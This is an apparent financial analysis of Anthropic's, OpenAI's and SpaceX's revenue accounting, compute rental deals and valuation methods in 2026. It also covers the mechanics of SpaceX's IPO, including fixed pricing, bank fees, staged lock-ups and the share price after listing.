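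Suppose a business pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model. The provider keeps $20 and passes $80 to the company that made the model. If the AI company reports gross revenue, it records $100 of sales and a $20 cost. If it reports net revenue, it records $80 of sales. Either way, it receives $80 and makes the same profit. With $60 of other costs, that profit would be $20, which is 20% of gross revenue or 25% of net revenue. US accounting rules generally require the gross method if the AI company controls the service before the customer receives it, and the net method if it acts as the provider's agent. Two companies selling similar products can report different revenue because their contracts differ.

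Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, which matters when investors compare Anthropic's $17 billion for the third quarter with OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was close to $70 billion by Anthropic's method, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion when annualized. This comparison slightly favors OpenAI, because it uses OpenAI's latest month but Anthropic's full quarter, and both companies were growing. Still, the two businesses are closer in size than their reported revenue suggests.

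AI stocks fell when the lower figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue came out, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so investors who had become more pessimistic about it could only sell shares in companies connected to it.

### What Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX

In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By the time SpaceX published its final prospectus in June, the deal also covered part of a second site, Colossus II. Google signed a similar agreement on 5 June for computing power to run its Gemini models.

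Anthropic has since expanded its contract. The June and October terms below come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings.

| Customer | Monthly fee | Capacity | Duration | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 Nvidia chips | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
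| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December | Chip count not given | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other |
| Google | $920 million, after a reduced rate until September 2026 | About 110,000 Nvidia chips | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice |

Google's full rate works out at about $8,400 per chip per month, while Anthropic's June rate was about $3,800. Google may be renting newer and more powerful chips, which would explain at least part of the difference.

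Anthropic's enlarged deal with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion if it runs its full term, up from a maximum of about $46 billion in June. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, compared with the $15 billion a year it agreed to in May.

SpaceX may not receive all of that money, however, because either company can end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May 2027. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short commitment. When SEC staff then asked why SpaceX had not published the contracts, its lawyers argued that it did not depend heavily on the deal because either side could leave, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

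That argument has become harder to make. In the third quarter, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's payments were nearly twice SpaceX's operating profit for the quarter. They were also almost equal to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic blamed for its operating loss. Neither company has confirmed that these are the same payments, and Cape Fear Advisors drew no firmer conclusion than Bloomberg's report allowed. If they are the same, much of the spending that pushed Anthropic into an operating loss helped SpaceX make a profit.

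SpaceX could probably find other tenants today. Besides Google, the start-up Reflection AI rents from it, according to 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Replacing a customer paying $3.1 billion a month would be harder, particularly if Anthropic left because demand for AI had weakened, since other AI companies would then also need less compute. SpaceX is buying equipment to use for years, but its largest customer may be able to give notice from January.

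Anthropic has told investors that it wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors took this to mean that Anthropic would end the SpaceX contracts first. But SpaceX can also end them by giving notice, so Anthropic could lose the capacity before its replacement is ready.

### Suppliers who are also investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own stakes in it, use its models and compete with it. Amazon lent the company $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more and is providing a credit line that opens in stages as it delivers computing power. Forlini reported that the chip supplier Broadcom could provide as much as $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure,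 with up to $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares when Anthropic listed.

Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI company, which spends the same $1 billion on the cloud company's services. The cloud company has its cash back, holds a stake in the AI company, and reports an extra $1 billion of revenue. Its shareholders may take that revenue as a sign of growing demand, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the cloud company's share price then rises, it can more easily raise money to invest in the AI company again. But if the AI company's value fell, the cloud company would lose money on its stake just as it was losing the AI company's orders.

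The usual reply is that the capacity is being used, and for Anthropic the evidence is good. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, about four times what Amazon had lent it through the notes. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Some of the revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its suppliers. But in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times the cost of its compute, and it was paying extra for capacity at short notice, which it would be unlikely to do if its existing data centers stood idle.

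Google's deal with SpaceX also suggests a real shortage of computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and sells computing power to Anthropic, yet it agreed to pay a competitor $920 million a month for more. Under the reported terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, Anthropic pays rent and SpaceX does not invest in Anthropic.

The charge is stronger against OpenAI. In the third quarter, its revenue covered less than half of its operating costs, even excluding stock-based pay. It had to cover the rest with money from its investors, who include large technology companies. OpenAI can depend on that money even if its models are heavily used, because it may be selling them for less than they cost to develop and run.

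Heavy use in 2026 is also weak evidence of whether customers will want, or pay for, the capacity these companies have ordered for 2029. Anthropic expects to pay more than $800 billion of its commitments after September 2027. About $214 billion of its total commitments is less certain, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits, or because someone has the right to cancel. Some of those suppliers plan to borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Musk wrote in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centers. He competes with those companies, so he is not a neutral observer, but Anthropic has warned its shareholders of a similar risk. If its suppliers cannot borrow, the capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more, or never arrive.

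## How investors put a value on the companies

Investors usually judge a share price against a company's profit, but these three companies had little profit to measure. SpaceX was losing money when it listed, Anthropic had just reported an operating loss, and OpenAI did not expect a profit before 2030. Analysts instead compared the price with revenue, estimated the cash each business might one day produce, or worked out what the company would have to earn to justify the price.

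### Comparing the price with revenue

The price-to-revenue ratio is the value of the whole company divided by a year's revenue. For fast-growing companies, analysts often multiply the latest quarter's revenue by four, because last year's total is out of date.

SpaceX was worth $1.78 trillion at its offer price of $135, according to the research firm PitchBook's *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026). Anthropic's offer price of $83 valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI has no offer price, but in October it was seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). That valuation was a target, and the deal was not complete, according to *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

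| Company | Valuation | Latest quarter's revenue | Annualized revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June offer price | $1.78 trillion | $4.69 billion (January to March) | $18.8 billion | 95 |
| Anthropic, November offer price | $1.5 trillion | $17.0 billion (July to September) | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, October target | $1.25 trillion | About $10 billion (July to September) | About $40 billion | 31 |

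The press learned OpenAI's third-quarter revenue only in November. On the second quarter's $6.7 billion, the ratio is 47.

OpenAI looks more expensive than Anthropic relative to revenue, partly because its revenue figure leaves out the partner's share of some sales made through partners. INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* compared earlier valuations of 20.5 times revenue for Anthropic and 34 times for OpenAI, and expected the gap to narrow if both companies used the same method. In September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was 1.4 times as high by Anthropic's method as by its own. If the same proportion held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's ratio of value to revenue would fall from 31 to about 22, the same as Anthropic's.

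The SpaceX and Anthropic valuations are also based on different kinds of share count. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so it includes shares that options, stock awards and convertible securities would create. SpaceX's figure is roughly its 13.1 billion existing shares multiplied by $135. Including the additional shares for SpaceX too would push its ratio above 95.

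Even without that adjustment, SpaceX's ratio was far outside the normal range. In *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, a report from the research firm Morningstar, Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared it with earlier technology listings. Microsoft went public at 4 times revenue, Google at 12, Amazon at 18 and Meta at 22. The Morningstar analysts divided SpaceX's value by a full year's revenue. On that basis, using revenue for the 12 months to September, Anthropic's ratio was between 40 and 45, so its ratio of 22 is not comparable with Meta's.

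When revenue grows fast enough, a company's valuation can rise while falling as a multiple of revenue. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) traced Anthropic's valuation from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and answered the charge of a bubble by pointing to how fast its revenue was growing. The accounts support that answer, because the valuation was about 32 times annualized revenue in September 2025 and the ratio had fallen by a third by May.

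### Why SpaceX's published ratios differ

Published ratios of SpaceX's valuation to its past revenue ranged from 67 to 105, mainly because writers used different valuations and revenue periods. Owens and colleagues divided $1.75 trillion by 2025 revenue and got 94. Axios (2026) used revenue for the 12 months to March 2026 and wrote in May that a valuation of $2 trillion was in sight, which would put the ratio above 100. Granda instead used a forecast of $37.5 billion for 2026 revenue, which gave a ratio of about 48 at the offer price.

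The valuation-to-revenue ratio of 67 is harder to explain. Multiples.vc gave ratios of both 67 and 90 in the same article, and paired 67 with a valuation of $1.75 trillion. That would require revenue of about $26 billion, more than SpaceX had reported for any 12 months. But $1.25 trillion, the combined value of SpaceX and xAI when they merged in February, is 67 times 2025 revenue. The ratio may therefore have been calculated from the merger value and later paired with the higher valuation.

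SpaceX's price-to-revenue ratio has also fallen quickly. At the June offer price, it drops from 95 to about 30 when calculated with annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Valuing each business separately

A revenue ratio gives the same weight to a dollar of revenue from Starlink, which is profitable, as to one from xAI, which spent about three dollars for each dollar it earned in 2025. To value the businesses separately, analysts use a discounted cash flow model. They forecast the cash each business will produce every year, then reduce each amount to allow for the wait and the risk. The yearly rate they use for this reduction is the cost of capital. At a cost of capital of 8.37%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $45 today.

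Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, used that rate in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* to value SpaceX shortly before it listed. He had already made an estimate before the prospectus came out. After reading it, he doubled his forecast for xAI's eventual annual revenue to $160 billion, but cut its expected operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit, from 45% to 25%. Together, these changes raised xAI's implied annual operating profit only slightly, from $36 billion to $40 billion. He assumed margins of 45% for rockets and 60% for Starlink.

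Damodaran valued the three businesses at $1.22 trillion. Adding the $75 billion expected from the IPO brought the total to about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $100 a share. He thought the shares were too expensive at $135, but that they might well rise after the listing because traders would follow market sentiment.

Morningstar's *When Unicorns Fly* (2026) gave a lower estimate, valuing SpaceX at $780 billion, and described the AI business as a threat to the company's value. Owens and colleagues then valued the shares at $63 each, or about $830 billion in total, including the cash SpaceX was about to raise. Rockets and Starlink accounted for about $40 of the $63. The value of the AI business depended mostly on whether SpaceX could run data centers in orbit, so the analysts weighted three outcomes by their probability.

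| Outcome for orbital data centers | Probability | Value of AI business | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| They win a fifth of AI computing capacity by 2040 | 7% | $1,370 billion | $96 billion |
| They work, but win only about 4% | 50% | $284 billion | $142 billion |
| They fail, and SpaceX gives up around 2028 | 43% | −$82 billion | −$35 billion |
| Weighted total | 100% | | $203 billion |

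To justify $135 a share, an investor would have to give the best outcome a 77% chance and rule out the worst.

SpaceX's AI revenue has since grown faster than Morningstar expected. Owens and colleagues forecast $15.7 billion for 2026, and the business took in almost half of that in the third quarter. Morningstar's *SpaceX Earnings* still valued the shares at only $62 after the second quarter, arguing that the cost of SpaceX's AI investments outweighed the rent from its data centers.

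### The banks' forecasts and the claimed market

The banks selling the shares were much more optimistic. Goldman Sachs privately projected that SpaceX's revenue would reach $474 billion in 2030, and Morgan Stanley forecast $330 billion. Revenue was $18.7 billion in 2025, so it would have to grow by 91% a year to meet Goldman's forecast and 78% a year to meet Morgan Stanley's. In Morningstar's middle scenario, revenue is only $178 billion even in 2035. Both banks helped lead the offering and earned fees from it, so investors had reason to be cautious about their forecasts.

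In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated its total addressable market, the sales available if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion, according to Fortune's *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (2026). AI made up $26.5 trillion of this, most of it from business applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office expects the entire US economy to produce $46.7 trillion in 2035.

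Damodaran wrote that the claimed market "borders on fantasy". He guessed that it included most of what the world's businesses spend on their operations. He estimated the market for AI sold to businesses at $3 trillion to $4 trillion and forecast that xAI would get 4% to 5% of it. He noted that inflated market estimates are common in prospectuses. Uber, for example, claimed a market of $5.7 trillion when it listed in 2019.

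### How much the choice of method matters

Analysts can also value each business by applying the price-to-revenue ratios of similar listed companies. Granda did this for SpaceX and got a total of $289 billion using typical ratios for each industry, or $1.67 trillion after adjusting for growth.

Granda's preferred value for rockets and Starlink was about $1.5 trillion, because he thought Starlink's high margins justified valuation ratios near the top of its industry. Morningstar's $40 a share for the same two businesses works out at about $525 billion. Morningstar owns PitchBook, so the two estimates for the most predictable part of SpaceX came from the same company, yet they differed almost threefold.

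Estimates for Anthropic are even further apart. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) set out a valuation two days after the company published its accounts. Damodaran arrived at $1.48 trillion, very close to the later offer price, and assumed that revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). His revenue estimates for that year ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. The research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026).

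Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubted that anyone could make such forecasts. He suggested that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably came down to assuming permanent growth of 3% or 3.5% a year. Analysts commonly value the years beyond their forecast by dividing one year's cash by the cost of capital minus the growth rate. With a cost of capital of 8.25%, raising growth from 3% to 3.5% increases that value by only about 10%, so Phalippou overstated the effect. But his broader point that the inputs matter more than the mathematics is sound. The revenue in Damodaran's best case, for example, is 7.5 times that in his worst.

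### Working backwards from the price

An investor can work out how well a company must perform to justify its price without choosing a forecast. For example, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price, and an investor could calculate how well it would have to perform to give shareholders a return of 10% a year for nine years.

- Value needed after nine years: $1.5 trillion × 1.1⁹ = about $3.5 trillion.
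- Profit needed, if investors then pay 25 times earnings: $3.54 trillion ÷ 25 = about $141 billion a year.
- Revenue needed, if a quarter of it becomes profit: about $566 billion a year.

The same assumptions give these results for all three companies:

| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue at that time | Revenue needed after nine years | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $1.78 trillion | $18.8 billion | $672 billion | 49% |
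| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $566 billion | 27% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | About $40 billion | $472 billion | 32% |

Amazon had the highest sales of any US company in the year to this spring, at $742 billion, according to *SpaceX needs to grow at a rate no company has ever achieved* (Tully, 2026).

Investors appear to expect Anthropic's revenue to grow much faster than 27% a year at first. The company's valuation rested on forecasts of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, according to Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. If revenue reaches that level, growth of about 16% a year would then take it to $566 billion by 2035.

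The calculation leaves out dividends and any new shares. New shares would shrink existing holders' stakes, so if Anthropic's share count grew by 2% a year, the company would need revenue of $676 billion to give shareholders the same return. Dividends would lower the revenue needed, because shareholders would receive part of their return in cash.

The multiple of earnings that investors will pay in nine years is also a guess. If it is 20 instead of 25, Anthropic would need $707 billion of revenue.

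Published calculations for SpaceX are even more demanding. David Trainer, who runs New Constructs, calculated that SpaceX would need $1.1 trillion of revenue in 2035 to justify a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Tully took this to assume a return of about 10% a year. The simpler method above gives about $660 billion for the same valuation. Part of the difference may be because Trainer used a discounted cash flow model, which also subtracts spending on equipment. Owens and colleagues assumed a valuation of 25 times earnings and found that SpaceX would need $227 billion of operating profit in 2035, which is 60 times what it earned outside AI in 2025.

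### Objections to the valuations

Cheaper competitors could force Anthropic and OpenAI to cut their prices. CNBC, cited by The Week, warned about inexpensive models from Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Western companies such as Mistral. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* added that a price war with the large technology companies could also hold back revenue.

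So far, customers have kept paying for Claude despite these alternatives, and Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year. Lower prices might also lead customers to use more AI. But Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute, so lower prices would probably reduce its margin even if revenue kept growing. If its profit margin were 15% instead of 25%, Anthropic would need $943 billion in revenue instead of $566 billion to justify its offer price.

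Businesses may also adopt AI more slowly than the forecasts assume. The Week cited the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who noted that OpenAI was aiming for $280 billion of revenue by 2030. OpenAI would need its corporate customers to use its models across sales, finance, healthcare and other work, but many were still unsure whether AI was reliable enough for important decisions. Olson expected them to adopt it eventually and saw the timing as the problem.

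OpenAI's corporate sales have grown quickly since then, doubling in the third quarter. A delay would still raise the revenue a company needs, because shareholders want a return for every year they wait. If Anthropic took 11 years instead of nine to reach the required value, it would need $685 billion of revenue rather than $566 billion.

Critics of high private valuations often point to WeWork, which rented out shared offices. In January 2019, an investment by SoftBank valued it at $47 billion, a price set by a few private backers. WeWork published its prospectus in August, and public investors objected to its losses and to its founder's control. Within weeks, its advisers were considering a valuation as low as $10 billion, and the company withdrew the listing at the end of September.

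Anthropic has compute commitments of up to 20 years, while many of its customers can leave at will. WeWork had a similar mismatch between its long leases and customers who could leave at short notice, but its losses were about as large as its revenue, whereas Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was about 3% of revenue. Public investors have also paid more for SpaceX and Anthropic than private investors did in the companies' last private funding rounds, while OpenAI still relies on a private valuation.

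Uber may be a more useful precedent, because it did complete its listing, in 2019. It built a lasting business, but The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions* noted that its shares took four years to rise reliably above their offer price, and did so only after its cash flow turned positive. An investor who bought an S&P 500 index fund instead would have done better.

### Why SpaceX was a poor yardstick for the model-makers

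One company's ratio was a poor guide to another's value, although SpaceX's price was an obvious comparison for the other two because it listed first. Anthropic would have been worth about $6.5 trillion in November at SpaceX's ratio of 95, and SpaceX about $410 billion in June at Anthropic's ratio of 22.

Starlink brought in 61% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and AI about 17%. Multiples.vc argued that a single valuation ratio for SpaceX blends three businesses with almost nothing in common. Buying the shares for Starlink did not imply any view on what Claude or ChatGPT might be worth.

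The AI part of SpaceX is a poor comparison too, because much of its revenue comes from renting computers to other AI companies, including Anthropic. Granda described the extra value investors placed on this business as a bet that the shortage of compute would last and the rental contracts would hold. He thought xAI was losing the race to build the best models.

The shortage of compute raises SpaceX's rental income and Anthropic's costs. If it ends because suppliers build more compute, both will fall, which would hurt SpaceX and help Anthropic. If it ends because customers stop buying AI, both companies will suffer. A drop in SpaceX's share price could therefore be good or bad news for Anthropic and OpenAI, and investors could not tell which from the price alone.

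## How SpaceX sold its shares

SpaceX set most of the terms of its listing itself. It named a price before its road show, sold less than 5% of its stock, paid its banks a fraction of their usual fee, and offered individuals up to three times the portion they normally get in an IPO. Investors who bought at the offer price of $135 were up 57% on paper two trading days after the debut, but down 2% by 4 December.

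### From filing to first trade

The sale took ten weeks, from the confidential filing on 1 April to the first trade on 12 June. SpaceX published a prospectus on 20 May, but it gave neither a price nor a number of shares, as Axios noted. On 3 June, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each.

That number of shares is $75 billion divided by $135. Lipschultz and Ludlow had written in April that SpaceX might raise up to $75 billion, so the company seems to have chosen the total and the price first and calculated the number of shares from them.

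- Main offering: 555,555,555 × $135 = $75 billion.
- Over-allotment option: 83,333,333 × $135 = $11.25 billion.
- Total: $86.25 billion.

The shares first traded at $150 and closed that day at $161, which was $26, or 19%, above the offer price. The money left on the table, which is that gain multiplied by the 555.6 million shares sold, was about $14.4 billion, or $16.6 billion including the over-allotment shares.

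### One price, no range

During the road show, investors could only decide how many shares they wanted at $135, an approach Reuters called "take-it-or-leave-it stock pricing". SpaceX had planned to brief large investors in April, so it probably already had some idea of what they would pay.

A fixed price gave SpaceX some protection against a weak market. The Nasdaq index fell more than 7% from its high on 1 June before recovering a little on 11 June, according to the New York radio station WNYC. If SpaceX had set a price range instead, the banks might have pressed for a price near the bottom. But the fixed price also meant that SpaceX gained nothing when demand turned out to be strong.

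The $14.4 billion looks less like a mistake in hindsight, because the shares fell below $135 within about a month. On 4 December, the stock SpaceX sold for $86.25 billion was worth $84.3 billion.

### What the banks earned

The banks received $0.90 a share, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*. That comes to $500 million, or about 0.67% of the $75 billion main offering. They earned no fee on the over-allotment shares. US underwriters typically charge 4% to 7%, and even 4% would have cost SpaceX $3 billion.

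In its closing announcement, SpaceX reported gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion instead of $86.25 billion, probably because it had already subtracted the $500 million fee and the $55 million it expected to spend on other costs.

Banks may accept a low fee to win other business from a client. Affiliates of the five lead banks were already lending to SpaceX or administering its loans, and Morgan Stanley had advised it on the merger with xAI.

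The New York Times reported in April that Musk had also required banks working on the listing to buy subscriptions to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that some had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year. If the 23 banks had split the fee for the sale equally, each would have received about $22 million. The lead banks would normally get much more and the others less, so a large Grok contract could have cost a smaller bank everything it earned from the sale.

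The banks' Grok subscriptions returned part of the fee to SpaceX, which counted the money as AI revenue. The subscriptions were weak evidence of demand for Grok, since the banks had another reason to buy it.

### Who could buy at $135

SpaceX was considering selling as much as 30% of the main offering to individuals, which would have been $22.5 billion of shares. It let them order through Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*Trade, at the same price and time as institutions. It also made public offerings in Canada, the UK, Japan, Australia and Switzerland, and offered up to 55.6 million shares to individuals in the European Union under its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the banks refused orders from Hong Kong and mainland China because of concerns about export controls and regulation.

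SpaceX reserved up to 5% of the offering, worth $3.75 billion, for employees and people its executives chose, who could include business contacts, friends and relatives. These shares had no lock-up, so their owners could sell them on the first day of trading.

Other buyers were also legally free to sell. But several banks and brokers reportedly warned clients that they might get no SpaceX shares if they had a history of flipping (selling IPO shares soon after the debut for a quick profit). Such warnings are fairly common and help hold up the price in the first days of trading, which benefits the company, its banks and the existing shareholders who cannot yet sell.

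The warnings were less helpful to buyers, because the first week was the best time to sell. An investor who bought 100 shares at $135 could have made about $7,600 by selling at the record close on 16 June, but would have been down about $300 if they still held them on 4 December.

### From $211 to $132

SpaceX's shares closed at a record $211.39 on their third day of trading (Carter, 2026, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*). They peaked at just over $225, which valued the company at almost $3 trillion (Tangermann, *SpaceX Stock Has Officially Fallen Below Its Opening Price*).

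Before options on SpaceX shares began trading on 16 June, investors who thought the price was too high had few ways to bet against it. They can normally borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, but most SpaceX shares were under lock-up. Options gave them another way, since these contracts can pay off when a share price falls. The shares fell 5% on 17 June, their first decline, according to *SPCX Stock Suffers First Post-IPO Drop* (Sri, 2026). *SpaceX Shares Down Nearly 20 Percent From Post-IPO High* (Moran, 2026) reports that they fell nearly 12% on 22 June, to about $162.

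By mid-July, the shares were below $135. The banks had already exercised their over-allotment option in full, so they had no need to buy shares. By the end of July, the stock was down almost 50% from its high, according to The New York Times' *SpaceX's bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*.

The price recovered to $171.92 on 6 October but fell to $127.44 by 25 November, according to FutureSearch. Carter gave the closing price on 4 December as $132.01. The result for each buyer depended heavily on when they bought:

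| Bought at | Price | Gain or loss by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 11 June | $135.00 | −2% |
| First trade, 12 June | $150.00 | −12% |
| First close, 12 June | $161.00 | −18% |
| Record close, 16 June | $211.39 | −38% |
| Close on 6 August | $114.92 | +15% |
| Close on 6 October | $171.92 | −23% |

### Borrowing and buying after the listing

Within days of listing, SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, according to *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (Duprey, 2026). A high share price makes such a purchase cheaper for existing shareholders because SpaceX issues fewer new shares. The purchase would take 300 million new shares at $200 each, compared with 444 million at $135.

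On 22 June, SpaceX also began selling bonds to repay a bridge loan, a short-term loan used until longer-term funding is arranged, although it had $100.8 billion in cash three days earlier, according to Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) announces inaugural offering of senior unsecured notes*. Investors ordered more than three times the $20 billion of bonds on offer, and SpaceX raised the amount to $25 billion. The bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay 5.35% to 6.65% a year, so SpaceX will pay between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion in interest each year.

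The bridge lenders included affiliates of the banks that had just sold the shares, so those banks got their money back and bond investors took over the risk. The bond sale unsettled shareholders, and the 12% drop in the share price came on the day it began. But the shares had already fallen on the two previous trading days, so the bonds were probably not the only cause.

### Better results, lower price

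SpaceX's quarterly revenue has grown much faster than its share price. It roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The company's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, then forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, according to Carter. The midpoint is more than seven times the revenue of the same quarter in 2026.

Yet the stock was slightly below its offer price in early December. Investors in June had already paid for years of rapid growth, and most of the new revenue comes from an AI business that needs enormous spending. Carter calculated that if SpaceX met its forecast and kept its third-quarter operating margin of 19%, it would earn about $21 billion a year after tax. Its market value on 4 December was about $1.8 trillion, roughly 85 times that amount.

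### The banks' price targets

In July, 17 of the 23 banks that had sold the shares published price targets, their analysts' estimates of what the stock would be worth in 12 to 18 months. All 17 targets were well above the offer price, ranging from Stifel's $190 to Raymond James's $800. Morgan Stanley's was $300, the other 14 were between $200 and $250, and the median was $225. Within days, the stock fell below $135.

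Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor and leading authority on IPOs, called this "copycat" behavior. He thought SpaceX was so hard to value that analysts stayed close to one another's numbers and added a large percentage gain in a "mechanical" way. The company was losing money when it listed, and few listed businesses resembled it.

Copying would explain why the targets were so close together, but not why they were all so high. A more likely reason for that is that the banks had just sold the stock to their clients and could hope for more work from SpaceX. Morningstar, which had no part in the sale, valued the shares at $63.

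The analysts' targets may have been similar because they all worked from the same prospectus and company forecasts. The targets run to the second half of 2027, and SpaceX's revenue has since grown very quickly, but the stock would have to rise 70% from its 4 December price to reach $225. The analysts were slow to react to the fall. On 21 August, with the shares at $137, TIKR's *SpaceX Stock Drops Below IPO Price as Massive Insider Share Unlock Begins* still gave a target of $216.

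### A lock-up in stages

SpaceX spread the release of its existing shares for sale over more than a year. The dates below are counted from 11 June under the rules in its June prospectus.

| Date | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2026 | 911.5 million |
| 20 August | 319.0 million |
| 9 September | 319.0 million |
| 10 September | 59.1 million, held by insiders such as directors |
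| 24 September | 328.4 million |
| 9 October | 328.4 million |
| 22 October | 1.3 billion |
| 24 October | 328.4 million |
| 8 December | 797.6 million |
| Early 2027 to summer 2027, in six steps | 1.76 billion |
| June 2027 | 6.4 billion, all Musk's |

SpaceX tied the two largest share releases of 2026 to its quarterly results. Holders could sell from the second full trading day after each report, so other investors had time to study the figures first.

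Investors did much of their selling before the first release of locked-up shares. The stock fell nearly 14% on 5 August, then rose 6.1% to $114.92 the next day, when those shares became available, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. Fortune (2026) found no coordinated rush to sell among employees and other insiders. The release covered 20% of the shares under the 180-day lock-up, or about 7% of the company, not about 20% of the company as Fortune reported.

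The fall on 5 August came just after SpaceX's second-quarter results, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the lock-up. The Star's *SpaceX stock climbs as shares available for trading more than double* (2026) also mentioned the company's operating losses and plans for heavy AI spending. Carolane de Palmas, an analyst at the broker ActivTrades, told the paper that the larger supply of shares would probably keep the price volatile even if insiders sold little.

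Later releases went less smoothly. The stock fell more than 4% on 9 September, from $153.47 the day before, according to a market report on zerolivenews. It fell about 9% on 22 October, two trading days after SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company. Carter reported that about 197 million shares were traded that day. Even if insiders had made every sale, they would have sold only about 15% of the 1.3 billion shares that became available.

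Robert Greifeld, a former chief executive of Nasdaq, had warned on CNBC that some early investors would not be sensitive to price. He argued that someone who has made 20 times their money might not care whether they end up with 19.5 times or 21.

The 180-day lock-up ends after the market closes on Tuesday 8 December, so 9 December is the first full day on which holders can sell the remaining 797.6 million shares. These shares are worth about $105 billion at the 4 December price and equal more than eight days of average trading.

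The December release is this large because an earlier release depended on the share price. Holders could have sold an extra 10% of their locked shares in August if the stock had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of the ten trading days to 6 August. That would have left only 328.4 million shares for December. The stock closed below the $135 offer price on all ten days, so the extra shares stayed locked and were added to the December release.

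FutureSearch expects the share price to fall modestly, to about $123 on 7 January. Holders have known the date since June, and many have already had several chances to sell.

Musk's shares come out of lock-up in June 2027, but he could not sell them all at once on the open market. SEC rules limit how many unregistered shares an insider can sell in any three-month period to 1% of the class of stock or its average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. At recent volumes, that is about 470 million shares. SpaceX could remove the limit by registering his shares for sale.

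### Did SpaceX manufacture scarcity?

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, accused SpaceX of "the greatest degree of manufactured scarcity we've ever seen in an IPO". Index funds would have to buy the stock soon after it listed, and he expected them to need $30 billion to $50 billion of shares. That is 35% to 58% of everything SpaceX sold. He argued that this demand would push the price up sharply because so few shares were available. George Pearkes, an investment strategist, predicted before the listing that the stock would rise very quickly and then fall dramatically, leaving individual investors with large losses.

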